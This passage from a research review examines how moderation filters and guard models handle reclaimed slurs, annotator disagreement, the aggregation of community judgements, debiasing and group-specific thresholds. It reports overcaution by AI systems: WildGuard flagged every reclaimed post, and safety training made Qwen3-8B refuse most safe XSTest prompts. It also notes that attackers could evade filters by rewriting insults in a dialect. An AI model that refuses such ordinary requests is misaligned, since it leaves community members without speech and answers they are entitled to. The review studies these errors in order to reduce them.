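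An F1 of 0.64 is also lower than the roughly 0.74 a system would score by calling all 300 posts reclaimed, even though that system would miss every insult. Editing a policy is supposed to change what counts as harmful, but here it worked largely like raising the threshold. An operator who judged the edit by F1 alone could conclude that the system had become better at recognizing reclaimed slurs when it had mostly become more lenient.

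The general-purpose models received a longer prompt with definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use and an instruction to assume the author was in-group. GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's service moved closer to the communities' labels. Llama 3.1 and WildLlama mostly changed correct answers to incorrect ones. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave the same answers regardless of the prompt.

The definitions in the new prompt changed the models' explanations more consistently than their verdicts. "Reclamatory", a word from that prompt, became one of the most characteristic terms in explanations of why a post was *derogatory*. The models were repeating the criteria whichever answer they gave. Before the change, they had more often cited something in the post, such as an emoji or a playful tone.

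These results are weak evidence about the best current systems, because GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 all date from 2024 and most of the models tested are small. WildGuard's developers built it to check requests to chatbots, so a post that makes no request is an unusual input. The comparison also converts different outputs into the same two labels, for example by counting any "unsafe" verdict from Llama Guard 3 as "derogatory". OpenAI's service normally returns only scores, yet the study also reports written labels and reasons from it.

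The posts and their labels also have limits. Nearly half the posts came from DynaHate, which includes examples people wrote to fool a hate speech detector. Under majority voting, three people's view can count as correct even when two others from the same community disagreed. Low agreement with such a vote is weaker evidence that a system failed than low agreement with a unanimous judgement, but neither problem excuses a system that flags every reclaimed post.

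### MultiPRIDE and the value of an author's profile

Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) report on a larger test in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*. It was a competition to detect reclaimed LGBTQ slurs, run as part of an Italian campaign for evaluating language technology. The organisers collected 4,983 social media posts in Italian, Spanish and English, and 165 native speakers labelled them, with five labelling each post. Nineteen teams built systems using 60% of the posts, and the organisers scored the systems on the rest.

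The main measure was macro F1, which averages the F1 for reclaimed posts and the F1 for all other posts. In the table, the last column gives the agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| Language | Reclaimed posts | Best score, post alone | Best score, post and author's profile | Annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 346 of 1,811 | 0.898 | 0.902 | 0.60 |
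| Spanish | 221 of 1,461 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.30 |
| English | 147 of 1,711 | 0.642 | Not tested | 0.16 |

Systems did best in the language where people agreed most on the labels. A system can't reliably predict a label that people assign inconsistently, so inconsistent labeling may explain part of the poor result in English. English also had the fewest reclaimed examples to learn from.

A system can score close to the best macro F1 and still do badly on reclaimed posts. The system in *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara) scored 0.62 in English, close to the best result, but it found only 32% of the reclaimed posts, and 70% of the posts it labelled reclaimed were not. In Spanish it found 87.5% of the reclaimed posts, but 63% of those it labelled reclaimed were not. A platform that used such a system to exempt reclaimed slurs from removal would fail to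 exempt most reclaimed posts in English and would exempt many other posts by mistake in Spanish.

The strong Italian results may be partly due to vocabulary. Three altered spellings of an anti-gay slur, including "forcio" for "frocio", appeared 61 times in the reclaimed test posts and never in the others. A system could learn to label these posts correctly from the spelling alone. The organisers had also searched for posts containing words such as "pride" and "rainbow", which may have given systems another shortcut.

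The task is also easier in one respect than separating reclaimed slurs from attacks, because posts that weren't reclaimed didn't have to be hateful. Many just used an ordinary word such as "trans". A system could score well by recognising these neutral posts and still confuse a slur used as a greeting with one used as an insult.

Since so much depends on the speaker, Ferrando and colleagues expected authors' profiles to help in Italian and Spanish, the two languages that had them. But in 15 of the 24 comparisons between runs with and without profiles, the run with profiles scored lower. The largest gain was about 0.03. Teams blamed profiles such as "Music lover" or "Madrid", which said nothing useful about the author and diluted the signals in the post.

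Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) tried to extract more information from the profiles. They assumed that LGBTQ people are more likely to use certain slurs in a reclaimed way, so they trained one model to estimate whether an author was LGBTQ and used its output to help a second model detect reclaimed uses. Their best scores were 0.856 in Italian and 0.695 in Spanish, both below the organisers' simple baseline, which had the same information.

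These results suggest that short profiles are a poor source of information about identity, not that identity is unimportant. Annotators in the study by Dorn and colleagues changed their judgement of most texts when told who the author was. A system that has to guess the author's identity has much less reliable information than those annotators had.

Guessing whether someone is LGBTQ is also dangerous. On their project's web page, *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo warn that their author model is not a tool for identifying or exposing anyone as LGBTQ. A platform that stored such guesses could endanger users in countries that punish homosexuality, even if it collected them only to protect reclaimed speech.

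### When an attacker claims to belong

A platform could exempt users from a slur filter based on the identity they state in their profiles, which would avoid guessing but give attackers a reason to lie. Anyone can write "proud gay man" in a profile, and checking the claim would require honest users to prove something private.

The studies of reclaimed slurs don't measure how often people would lie about belonging to a group to qualify for an exemption. Profiles collected before the exemption exists are a poor guide, because users had nothing to gain from a false claim. The share of false claims would probably rise after the platform announced the exemption.

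How many false claims of membership an operator can tolerate depends on its cost ratio c. Suppose slur posts are harmful at the rates that Dorn and colleagues found, 15.5% for genuine members and 82.4% for outsiders, and that the outsider rate also applies to people who lie about being members. If c is 1, which puts the threshold at 50%, the operator could exempt everyone who claims membership until about half of the posts with such a claim came from liars. If c is 3, the limit falls to about one in seven. If c is above about 5.5, the operator couldn't exempt even genuine members, because their 15.5% risk exceeds the threshold.

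These limits are illustrative, since the texts weren't a random sample of posts and attackers who lie may be more harmful than other outsiders. They do show that an exemption can fail either because attackers abuse it or because an operator that considers missed harm much worse than false refusal may have reason to refuse genuine members too.

Membership also depends on the slur, so someone can't state it once for all of them. In the study by Dorn and colleagues, four of the six annotators said which of the slurs they identified with. All four chose "queer", two chose a slur for lesbians and only one chose a slur for trans people. A gay man who truthfully says he is LGBTQ is still an outsider to the slur for trans people.

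An operator could rely less on the author's identity by looking at how a post uses the slur. The annotators judged posts by outsiders less likely to be harmful if the posts quoted a slur, discussed the word, recalled hearing it or argued against someone who had used it. They judged in-group posts more likely to be harmful if the author applied the slur to somebody else. A rule that let anyone quote or discuss a slur would give attackers less reason to lie about their identity, though they could still disguise an insult as a quotation.

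The systems tested so far are poor at recognising these uses. Chance and Chang asked models to choose among eight contexts, such as quotation, counter-speech and sarcasm. GPT-4o was right 35% of the time, and 40% after receiving definitions. WildLlama's accuracy fell from 28% to 5% with definitions, because it began assigning nearly everything to three of the eight contexts. The annotators also found the task difficult, so some of these mistakes may be reasonable disagreements.

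### Chatbots asked about reclaimed words

Direct evidence is lacking on how often chatbots wrongly refuse requests to explain the history of a slur, interpret a message from a friend or write dialogue for a gay character. GPT-4o's weak agreement with community labels suggests it could misread a friend's message, but a model can misclassify a post and still answer a question about it helpfully.

WildGuard, a guard model that checks chatbot requests, flagged every reclaimed post that Chance and Chang gave it. If it also flagged a request that quoted one of those posts, a user asking whether the post was friendly would get no answer. Adding a question around the post might change the result, but Chance and Chang didn't test this.

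Developers may also have removed reclaimed language before training began. According to Autostraddle, a publication for queer women and non-binary people, Google used a list of "bad words" to filter the data for its T5 model, and a former employee said the team chose the list because it was "overly conservative". Autostraddle reports that this left T5 with little knowledge of queerness, and that Meta used the same data to train Llama. T5 is an old model, so the filtering could help explain errors in later chatbots but doesn't show that they make them.

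The speaker's identity matters much less for some requests involving reclaimed slurs than for others. Anyone can reasonably ask why activists reclaimed "queer", and refusing to answer protects nobody. A request for a friendly message containing the N-word is harder, because the chatbot doesn't know who will send or receive it. The user can say that both people are Black, but an attacker could say the same.

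## Do members of a community agree?

In the studies so far, members of the same community agreed about individual posts only a little more often than chance. Communities do seem to have an average view, which can differ from the average among outsiders. Researchers who test filters on reclaimed slurs still often treat the majority view among members of the targeted community as the right answer, and people who want an affected community to set its own threshold tend to speak of "the community's view".

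### Twenty-one people and three slurs

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) built the corpus that *Policy Over Purpose* used to test moderation systems. They collected about 12,000 posts from X, added examples from existing hate speech datasets, and chose 100 posts for each of three slurs: the N-word, an anti-gay slur and "bitch". Twenty-one people each labelled the posts for a slur that their own community has reclaimed.

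For each post, annotators said whether the slur was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory, whom it was aimed at and in what context. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech, first supposing that the author was in-group and then that the author was out-group. The table gives their agreement on four of the questions, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

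| Question | N-word | Anti-gay slur | "Bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this use derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| What kind of reclamation is it, if any? | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Report it if the author is in-group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it if the author is out-group? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

No agreement score in the study was above 0.33, and researchers usually want about 0.80 before they call agreement high. The annotators were unanimous about the kind of reclamation for only 3% to 7% of posts, and in nearly all of those they agreed that there was none.

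Annotators disagreed about which posts to report, but on average they thought the author's identity mattered. For the N-word, 24% of answers favoured reporting a post by an in-group author, and 54% favoured reporting the same post by an outsider. The figures were 29% and 56% for the anti-gay slur, and 41% and 56% for "bitch".

Annotators sometimes disagreed about what a post meant. One post joked that women "want a lemonade moment so bad", which one annotator took as a reference to Beyoncé and another found nonsensical. Other disagreements were more personal. Seven of the annotators were interviewed, and one, a trans person, said they did not reclaim the anti-gay slur because they thought of it as belonging to gay men who aren't trans. Another said "I don't know what a better world would be like", worried that removing a post to protect one person could harm others who use the word.

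Showing annotators the conversation around a post might settle disagreements about what it means, but not about how bad a wrong decision would be. Their yes-or-no answers about reporting depend on both judgments, so the study can't show whether they disagreed about how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

Chance and colleagues also compared Perspective's score for each post with the share of annotators who would report it. Across all three slurs, the average gap was 0.30 for in-group authors and 0.22 for outsiders, so Perspective's scores were closer to what annotators would want for outsiders. This difference comes from the N-word, for which the gaps were 0.42 and 0.14. For the anti-gay slur the gaps were almost equal (0.31 and 0.30), and for "bitch" the gap was slightly smaller for in-group authors (0.18 and 0.22).

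The gap of 0.14 also doesn't show that Perspective could pick out the posts annotators objected to. If six annotators had answered at random, saying yes 54% of the time, a filter that scored every post 0.54 would have had a gap of about 0.17. The 0.14 shows only that Perspective's scores for the N-word were at about the right level for outsiders. The gap of 0.42 is better evidence of a fault, because it shows that the scores were much too high for in-group authors.

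The researchers recruited a small sample through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in Machine Learning, so the annotators probably knew far more about AI than most members of their communities. In some places the paper gives six annotators for the anti-gay slur and nine for "bitch", and in another it gives the reverse, though the label counts fit the first version. The researchers gave the annotators no training and told them to answer from their own experience, which leaves more room for disagreement than a written policy would. The study is good evidence that members can disagree widely, but not of how widely a whole community disagrees.

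### An average without a consensus

Agreement is also low when people judge chatbots. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) analysed the judgements of 104 people in the United States who had each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations as safe or unsafe. Agreement within groups defined by race and gender ranged from 0.07 among Asian women to 0.24 among Latina women. Black raters agreed with one another (0.19) about as much as with everyone else (0.18).

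Asian women agreed more with outsiders (0.13) than with one another, which suggests that the category combined people with quite different views, but the sample included only nine Asian women. The researchers also warn that this measure may understate agreement in large groups, and other measures gave much higher figures.

Members and outsiders can still differ on average. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, and content about Asian people as less toxic. A developer who relied only on outsiders' ratings would therefore tend to get too many false refusals for some groups and too many missed harms for others.

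Estimating a community's average judgement reliably takes more people than most studies use. If agreement between individual judgements is about 0.2, the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing gives the average of six people's judgements a reliability of about 0.6, and it takes 16 people to reach 0.8. If agreement is zero, as it roughly was for judgements about outsiders' use of the N-word, adding people doesn't make the average more reliable.

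### Who gets protected when judgements are combined

In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Zhaodi Chen and Byungkyu Lee examined how the mix of people making the judgements affects protection. They used ratings from 16,221 people in the United States, covering 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with about five ratings per comment. Women, racial minorities and lesbian, gay and bisexual people asked for somewhat more removals than others, but agreement across all respondents was only 0.14.

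Chen and Lee then simulated moderation by different pools of people:

1. Draw 20 respondents with a chosen demographic mix.
2. Give each comment to one member of the pool who had rated it, and remove the comment if that person had asked for removal.
3. Measure how much less toxic each group finds the comments that remain, using the group's own ratings.
4. Repeat with 2,000 pools for each mix.

As the share of men in the pool rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in toxicity for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. When nearly all of the pool was non-LGB, the reduction was about 10% for LGB users and 18% for everyone else. LGB users received equal protection only when LGB people made up more than about 40% of the pool. They make up about 6% of US adults in the researchers' benchmark survey.

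When three of five reviewers had to agree on a removal, the figure rose to about 70%. Black users needed a pool that was about 60% Black to match white users under the same rule. Majority voting makes it hard for a small group to affect the result. If LGB people are 6% of a large pool, they will be the majority on only about one in 500 five-person panels.

The 40% figure may be too low. About 69% of the comments that LGB respondents rated had only one LGB rating. If an LGB moderator decided on one of these comments, the same person's toxicity rating also stood for all LGB users, so the simulation partly measured how well people agree with themselves. The majority-of-five version relied more on a model's predictions of how people would judge comments they hadn't rated, which may be one reason its figure is higher.

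People also don't always want a comment removed when they find it toxic. Requests for removal rose less steeply with toxicity ratings among LGB and Black respondents than among other respondents. Some comments that the study counts as failures to protect these users may therefore be ones they rated toxic but would have left up.

The study's main limitation is that it measures protection but not false refusals. It doesn't count how often the pools removed comments that members of a group had written or wanted to read. A pool that gave LGB users equal protection might also remove more of their own posts, and the simulation would not show it.

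### One threshold for a divided community

Suppose half of group B's members think a missed attack is as bad as 4 false refusals, and the other half think it is as bad as 20. The operator wants to follow B's view, so it averages the two ratios and gets 12. Since 12 is above 10, it selects the strict threshold. By the ratio of 4 that half the members hold, B then suffers 360 units of harm a day instead of 240 under the lenient threshold.

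Other ways of combining the same answers select other thresholds:

| Method | Threshold for B | Daily cost if c = 4 | Daily cost if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ratios (12) | Strict | 360 | 600 |
| Geometric mean of the ratios (8.9) | Middle | 270 | 750 |
| Majority vote, with one extra lenient member | Lenient | 240 | 1,040 |
| Majority vote, with one extra strict member | Strict | 360 | 600 |
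| Veto for each half | Whichever is already in place | Depends | Depends |

The simple average of members' ratios minimises B's total harm if false refusals are equally bad for everyone and members differ only about how bad missed attacks are. If instead missed attacks are equally bad for everyone and members differ about how bad false refusals are, the operator should average the inverse ratios, which give the number of missed attacks that are as bad as one false refusal. The average of 1/4 and 1/20 is 0.15, which corresponds to a ratio of about 6.7 and selects the middle threshold.

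Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs*, argue that a method for combining such ratios should give the same result whether people state them as A to B or B to A. The geometric mean does this, unlike the simple average.

Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If everyone in the lenient half claimed a ratio of 0, the average would fall to 10, where the strict and middle thresholds are equally good. The strict half could then secure the strict threshold by claiming 21. Conitzer, Brill and Freeman (2015), in *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, therefore favour the median, which gives people no reason to exaggerate.

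A majority vote in community B gives the same result as the median. One extra lenient or strict member is enough to move B to the threshold that member prefers. The middle threshold never wins, although it is nobody's worst option.

The wording of the survey can matter as much as the votes. In an example adapted from Conitzer and colleagues, three members each say how many false refusals would equal the harm from the fear a missed attack causes, and how many would equal the harm from the speech it silences. One member answers 8 and 4, another 4 and 8, and the last 4 and 4. The median is 4 for each question, so the combined ratio is 8, which selects the middle threshold. But the members' own totals are 12, 12 and 8, and their median of 12 selects the strict threshold.

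Minorities within a community can do even worse when a system learns several weights, such as how much the slur, the target and the author's identity each matter. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, modelled a majority and a minority with different weights. When the system averages everyone's weights, the minority's share of wins in disputed cases is smaller than its share of the population, even if everyone answers honestly. In this model, a minority of 25% would win about 20% of disputes if its weights were unrelated to the majority's, and about 9% if they were nearly opposite. If people answer strategically and their answers settle into a stable pattern, the majority wins every dispute.

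Feffer and colleagues also consider following one member chosen at random, which gives minorities their proportional share and gives nobody a reason to lie. In the example, this would select the lenient threshold half the time and the strict one the other half. The expected loss would be 300 as the lenient half values errors and 820 as the strict half does. Both halves would do better if the operator always used the middle threshold, which would reduce their losses to 270 and 750 respectively.

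A minority veto prevents one half of B from overruling the other, but B would then keep whichever threshold the operator started with, because every move between two of the thresholds is better for one half and worse for the other.

A veto over individual posts, by contrast, works like a much stricter threshold. Suppose each of five reviewers independently asks to remove 15% of comments, the average among respondents in the data that Chen and Lee used. A rule that removes a comment when any one reviewer objects would remove about 57% of them, compared with about 3% under majority vote. Real judgements aren't independent, so the actual difference would be smaller.

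Removing a comment after a single objection doesn't necessarily protect minorities better than others. With pools based on real populations, LGB users' reduction in toxicity was 7.6 to 15.6 points smaller than other users' when one objection was enough, and 4.2 to 6.4 points smaller under majority vote. Most people on those panels were not LGB, so most of the objections probably came from people who weren't LGB. The gap was smallest, at 1.9 to 3.0 points, when four of five reviewers had to agree, probably because that rule removes fewer comments and so protects everyone less.

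Perspective's scores for reclaimed slurs look more like the verdicts annotators reach when one person's objection is enough than when a majority decides. For the N-word with an in-group author, Chance and colleagues found a distance of 0.74 between Perspective's scores and the annotators' verdicts under majority vote, and 0.27 when one annotator's wish to report a post was enough.

An operator could publish the whole spread of B's answers, half choosing 4 and half choosing 20, along with how bad the errors at each threshold would be by each half's valuation. This doesn't select a threshold, but it lets people see who loses from the choice, which the average of 12 doesn't show. It might also lead them to choose the middle threshold as a compromise.

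Developers often discard disagreement among annotators. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 48 used a simple majority to resolve disagreements and 9 excluded the disputed examples. More than half of the datasets didn't report who the annotators were, so nobody can check whether the outvoted people belonged to the group under attack. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) proposes training models on disagreements within groups as well as between them. An operator using such a model would still have to decide whose predicted judgement to follow.

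### Does disagreement defeat the community's authority?

A critic of community control can argue that an operator can't follow the view of B's members if they don't share one. The operator can only follow a method for combining their answers, and in the example the choice of method alone can produce any of the three thresholds. An operator that chooses the method has in effect chosen the threshold, and it would be more honest to take responsibility for that. The critic can add that membership seems to be a poor predictor of a person's views, since the Black raters in the chatbot study agreed with one another barely more than with everyone else.

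If disagreement among its members disqualified a group from having a say, almost every group would be disqualified. The 16,221 people who judged online comments also agreed very little, and a company's own staff might agree no more if asked separately. Voters disagree about taxes and still have the right to vote on them. If B's members are entitled to a say because the errors affect them, each member has that claim, whether or not the others agree.

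Disagreement among members is a bigger problem for the argument that members know best. If they often disagree about what a post means, one member's opinion is weak evidence, and an operator shouldn't assume that a single adviser or a panel of five represents the community. The operator needs a larger sample, preferably random, that includes people from different parts of the community.

The operator could also let members choose how to combine their answers before anyone knows which threshold each method would select, which would make it harder to choose a method for its result. It could ask members separately what posts mean and how bad each error is, so that a misunderstanding about a song lyric isn't mistaken for a difference in values.

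Discussion can help with misunderstandings. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), annotators discussed their disagreements about hate speech instead of settling them by majority vote, which showed the researchers where people had interpreted the labels differently. Feffer and colleagues also recommend discussion alongside voting. But the two halves of B might understand each other perfectly and still choose 4 and 20.

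Some of these differences don't need a collective decision. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that smaller groups could set their own trade-offs, so B's two halves could use different thresholds in separate forums. Each forum would have fewer people to ask, so its estimate would be less reliable. In a space that both halves share, any single threshold will be wrong for some members, given how they weigh the errors.

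## Can both errors be reduced at once?

The two halves of B can't agree on a threshold, but both would gain from a filter that distinguished attacks on B from harmless messages more accurately. Suppose engineers retrain the filter until it refuses 15% of B's harmless messages and misses 15% of the attacks on B. It would then make 150 false refusals and miss 15 attacks a day. At c = 20 the cost is 150 + 15 × 20 = 450, compared with 600 at the strict threshold, the best of the existing three. The half that sets c at 4 would gain too:

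| Filter for B | Daily cost if c = 4 | Daily cost if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 360 | 600 |
| Middle | 270 | 750 |
| Lenient | 240 | 1,040 |
| Retrained | 210 | 450 |

The retrained filter misses as few attacks as the strict threshold and makes as few false refusals as the middle one, so it beats both at any cost ratio. It beats the lenient threshold when c is above about 3.1. Some of the dispute would remain, because A's error rates at the middle threshold (4% and 10%) would still be lower than B's.

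A repair improves separability if it lowers one error rate without raising the other, or while raising it by less than moving the threshold would. Researchers can check this only if they measure both errors for the same group, which few do.

The two errors may also need different fixes. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested language models as hate speech classifiers, using sentences in which only the group's name changed. With this control, the gaps between groups in missed harm remained, but the gaps in false refusals shrank towards zero. Without it, one model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 mistakes about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test set included for only some groups. Training on sentences with swapped names might therefore narrow the gap in missed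 harm but do little to stop models from wrongly flagging reclaimed slurs.

### Automated debiasing

Early fixes tried to stop classifiers from learning a link between African American English (AAE) and abuse. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou and colleagues started with a classifier that wrongly flagged 16.8% of harmless AAE tweets. Training it to rely on features other than dialect reduced this only to 16.1%. The best automated method, which trained the classifier on the hardest third of the examples to classify, reduced it to 13.7%. But on tweets by people who had reported their race, that method flagged Black authors 1.84 times as often as white authors, up from 1.74 times.

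Correcting the labels worked better. The researchers had GPT-3 translate AAE tweets labelled toxic into white-aligned English, and relabelled a tweet as harmless if a classifier found the translation harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. The false refusal rate for AAE fell to 12.7%, and the ratio between Black and white authors fell to 1.53.

Correcting a wrong label should help the classifier tell abusive text from harmless text, because it no longer learns a false rule. However, the researchers agreed with only 84% of a sample of 50 changes. If that rate held throughout, about 150 of the changes were wrong and taught the classifier that abuse was harmless. The study does not separately report how often the classifier missed harm in AAE, so some of the improvement may have come from the classifier becoming more lenient.

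Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, tried to remove information about dialect from the classifier's internal representation. A second model was trained to predict each tweet's dialect from that representation, which was adjusted until the predictions failed. With one version of this method, the share of AAE tweets wrongly labelled abusive fell from 10.7% to 8.6%. But the share wrongly labelled hateful rose from 1.5% to 4.4% for AAE tweets and from 2.3% to 5.8% for white-aligned tweets. The classifier also wrongly labelled fewer tweets in each dialect as normal, so it had mostly become stricter. The gap between the dialects narrowed partly because white-aligned tweets were treated worse, not only because AAE tweets were treated better.

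Hiding dialect may also remove useful information, because some words are insulting in one dialect and friendly in another. Halevy, Harris and colleagues used dialect instead in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021). When their general classifier flagged a tweet that a dialect detector identified as AAE, a second classifier trained on AAE made the final decision. They report that this substantially reduced racial bias with little effect on overall performance.

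This design can restore AAE posts that the first classifier wrongly flagged, but it can't catch abuse that the first classifier missed. The data also made false refusals hard to measure. In one collection, people had labelled 98% of the AAE tweets toxic, so only about 13 of the 502 AAE tweets in the test set counted as harmless. The second classifier learned from the same kind of labels, so it could repeat their mistakes.

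### Steering a model's internal state

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applies it to dialect. The researchers ran 7,000 pairs of AAE and standard English texts through a model and averaged the differences between the internal states each pair produced. They then added a small amount of the average to four of the model's layers each time the model ran.

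The researchers gave six open models the beginning of a text in AAE and asked them to choose between an AAE continuation and a standard English one. Steering raised the share of AAE choices by 18 to 24 percentage points. It also made the models more likely to give the same post the same sentiment label in both dialects, with agreement rising from 74% to 86% for Phi-4 and from 51% to 65% for Llama 3.1 70B. The models' choices for standard English text hardly changed, so an operator might not need to detect a user's dialect first.

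The study measured neither refusals nor hate speech detection, so it doesn't show an effect on either error. A model can give both versions of a post the same wrong label. The adjustment also moves the model's state towards the one AAE produces, so it might raise the scores in a filter that associates AAE with abuse. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal state controls refusal. Steering along that direction would work much like moving a threshold.

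### Guard models built for one place

Singapore's government uses a filter built for local speech, including Singlish, which mixes English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Tan, Chua and colleagues (*LIONGUARD 2*, 2025) trained it on 26,207 texts, mostly comments from Singaporean forums. An existing OpenAI model converts each text into numbers, and a small classifier turns these into risk scores. Retraining the classifier takes under two minutes on an ordinary processor, so its developers can update it often.

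On a Singlish test set, LionGuard 2 scored 88.1 on F1, while the best commercial or open system tested scored 69.6. Most of the improvement came from local data. The same design averaged 80.3 when the researchers trained it only on Singaporean comments, 45.3 with only public English datasets, and 81.5 with both. In Tamil, LionGuard 2 scored 66.6, below Google's 73.4, and adding machine-translated Tamil made it worse.

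Local examples probably helped the classifier separate harmful text from harmless text, since they teach it what local words mean. But the main results give F1 at a cut-off of 0.5 rather than the two error rates, and another cut-off might have suited some competitors better. LionGuard 2 also had an advantage on the Singlish test set, because members of its team built that set around the same definition of harm they used for the classifier. It scored 100 on one English test set, but that set contains only unsafe prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored the same.

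Small local models may also suit other languages. Azime and colleagues found that a fine-tuned guard model with 270 million parameters was competitive with the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma across ten African languages.

### Training near the boundary

López-Ávila and colleagues trained political refusals into Qwen3-8B, and their results are the clearest evidence that training can improve separability. Training only on harmful requests almost eliminated unsafe answers on three general tests but made the model refuse most of XSTest's safe prompts. Adding the paired requests gave a much better balance between the two errors.

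The table estimates separability before and after three kinds of training, assuming that the scores of harmful and harmless requests form bell curves of equal width:

| Training | False refusal rate | Missed harm rate | Estimated AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful political requests only | 2% to 74% | 26.3% to 0.1% | 0.97 to 0.95 |
| Adding benign halves of pairs | 32.9% to 4.2% | 8.1% to 12.3% | 0.90 to 0.98 |
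| ThinkSafe | 2% to 1.2% | 26.0% to 5.6% | 0.97 to above 0.99 |

The first row looks like the result of a much stricter threshold, with no gain in separability. Missed harm also rose in the second row, but under the same assumption, raising the threshold alone until false refusals fell to 4.2% would have increased it much more, to about 46%.

ThinkSafe, a method by Seanie Lee and colleagues, reduced both errors. It trains a model on its own refusals of many kinds of harmful request, while keeping the model's answers to benign requests close to the original ones. The figures in its row come partly from two different studies, so they are only roughly comparable. In the first and third rows, the two error rates also come from different test sets, and missed harm means an unsafe answer rather than a failure to refuse.

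López-Ávila and colleagues also added harmless requests that sound dangerous to the training data. False refusals fell, but the paper gives conflicting results for unsafe answers, which also fell according to the text but rose from near zero according to a chart caption.

The experiments covered political persuasion, not any community's dialect or slurs. A developer could apply the idea to group B by pairing a friendly use of a slur with an attack that uses the same slur. Members of B would have to write or check the pairs, and they often disagree about which uses are friendly.

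### Telling the model who is speaking

Information about the speaker should help only when the meaning depends on who is speaking. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Ng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such information affects a model when it shouldn't. The researchers took 3,000 posts that people had labelled hateful or not. They either introduced each post with a phrase such as "The Jamaican person said" or had Llama 3 8B rewrite it in a dialect.

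The table shows how often each model changed its verdict:

| Model | Singaporean speaker named | Singaporean dialect | Jamaican speaker named | Jamaican dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 15.3% | 18.5% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.0% | 12.0% | 3.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.5% | 23.0% | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.8% | 10.5% | 1.9% | 7.7% |

GPT-4 Turbo had classified 99% of the original posts correctly, so nearly all its changed verdicts must have been mistakes if the rewritten posts kept their meaning. But some rewrites changed the meaning, including one that turned a wish to shoot children into a recommendation of a "good ol' fashioned British bashing". Another 372 of the 15,000 rewrites were Llama's refusals to write offensive content, which a classifier should call harmless. The paper is also inconsistent about whether hateful or harmless verdicts changed more often,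 so the results show that the verdicts were unstable but not which error increased.

The speaker's identity matters for reclaimed slurs. Dorn and colleagues made GPT-3.5 better at separating harmful uses from harmless ones by telling it that the author was in-group and giving it worked examples. Chance and Chang added an exception to ShieldGemma's policy, but this mostly made the model more lenient.

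Authors' profiles were no substitute for such a statement in the MultiPRIDE competition. Ferrando and colleagues report that adding profiles lowered one system's score by 0.15. Tone of voice may be more informative. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) found that giving a classifier the audio as well as the words improved its performance and reduced false refusals of speech that mentioned a group. This could help with voice chat, though a recording also reveals more about the speaker.

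### What separate thresholds would require

An operator could keep the same filter and set a separate threshold for each group. This wouldn't make the filter better at telling harmful messages from harmless ones, and the operator would have to work out which group each message concerns, often by guessing.

Guessing which group a message comes from can cancel the benefit of separate thresholds. In the example, separate thresholds reduce total harm from 1,310 to 1,160 a day, because B gains 150 from the strict threshold. If the operator assigns a share *e* of each group's messages to the wrong group, B gains only 150 × (1 − *e*), while A loses 440 × *e* because some of its messages now face the strict threshold. The benefit disappears when *e* reaches 150/590, or about 25%.

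Existing methods come close to that limit. The model that Tedeschini and Fasulo used to guess whether authors were LGBTQ agreed with labels from another AI model, DeepSeek-V3.2, about 75% of the time in Italian and 79% in Spanish. These figures don't measure how often it agreed with what the authors would say about themselves.

The law may forbid such guesses even when they are accurate. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes data that reveal sexual orientation only indirectly. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cut-off scores in employment tests by race, religion, sex or national origin. That rule doesn't cover posts or chatbot requests,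 but it prohibits the same technique of setting different thresholds for different groups.

Setting a separate threshold for each language avoids having to guess a user's identity. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) describes a system that used language-specific decision boundaries for reclaimed slurs. The system beat the competition's baseline in Spanish but fell below it in Italian and English. It had several other components, so the boundaries may not have caused the low scores. A single threshold for English would still treat AAE the same as other English.

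People would also adapt to group thresholds. If AAE had a more lenient threshold, an attacker could ask a chatbot to rewrite an insult in AAE, as researchers already do to produce test data. If B had a stricter threshold, B's members could avoid it by giving up their dialect, which would further burden the people the threshold was meant to protect.

### Partial answers, questions and human review

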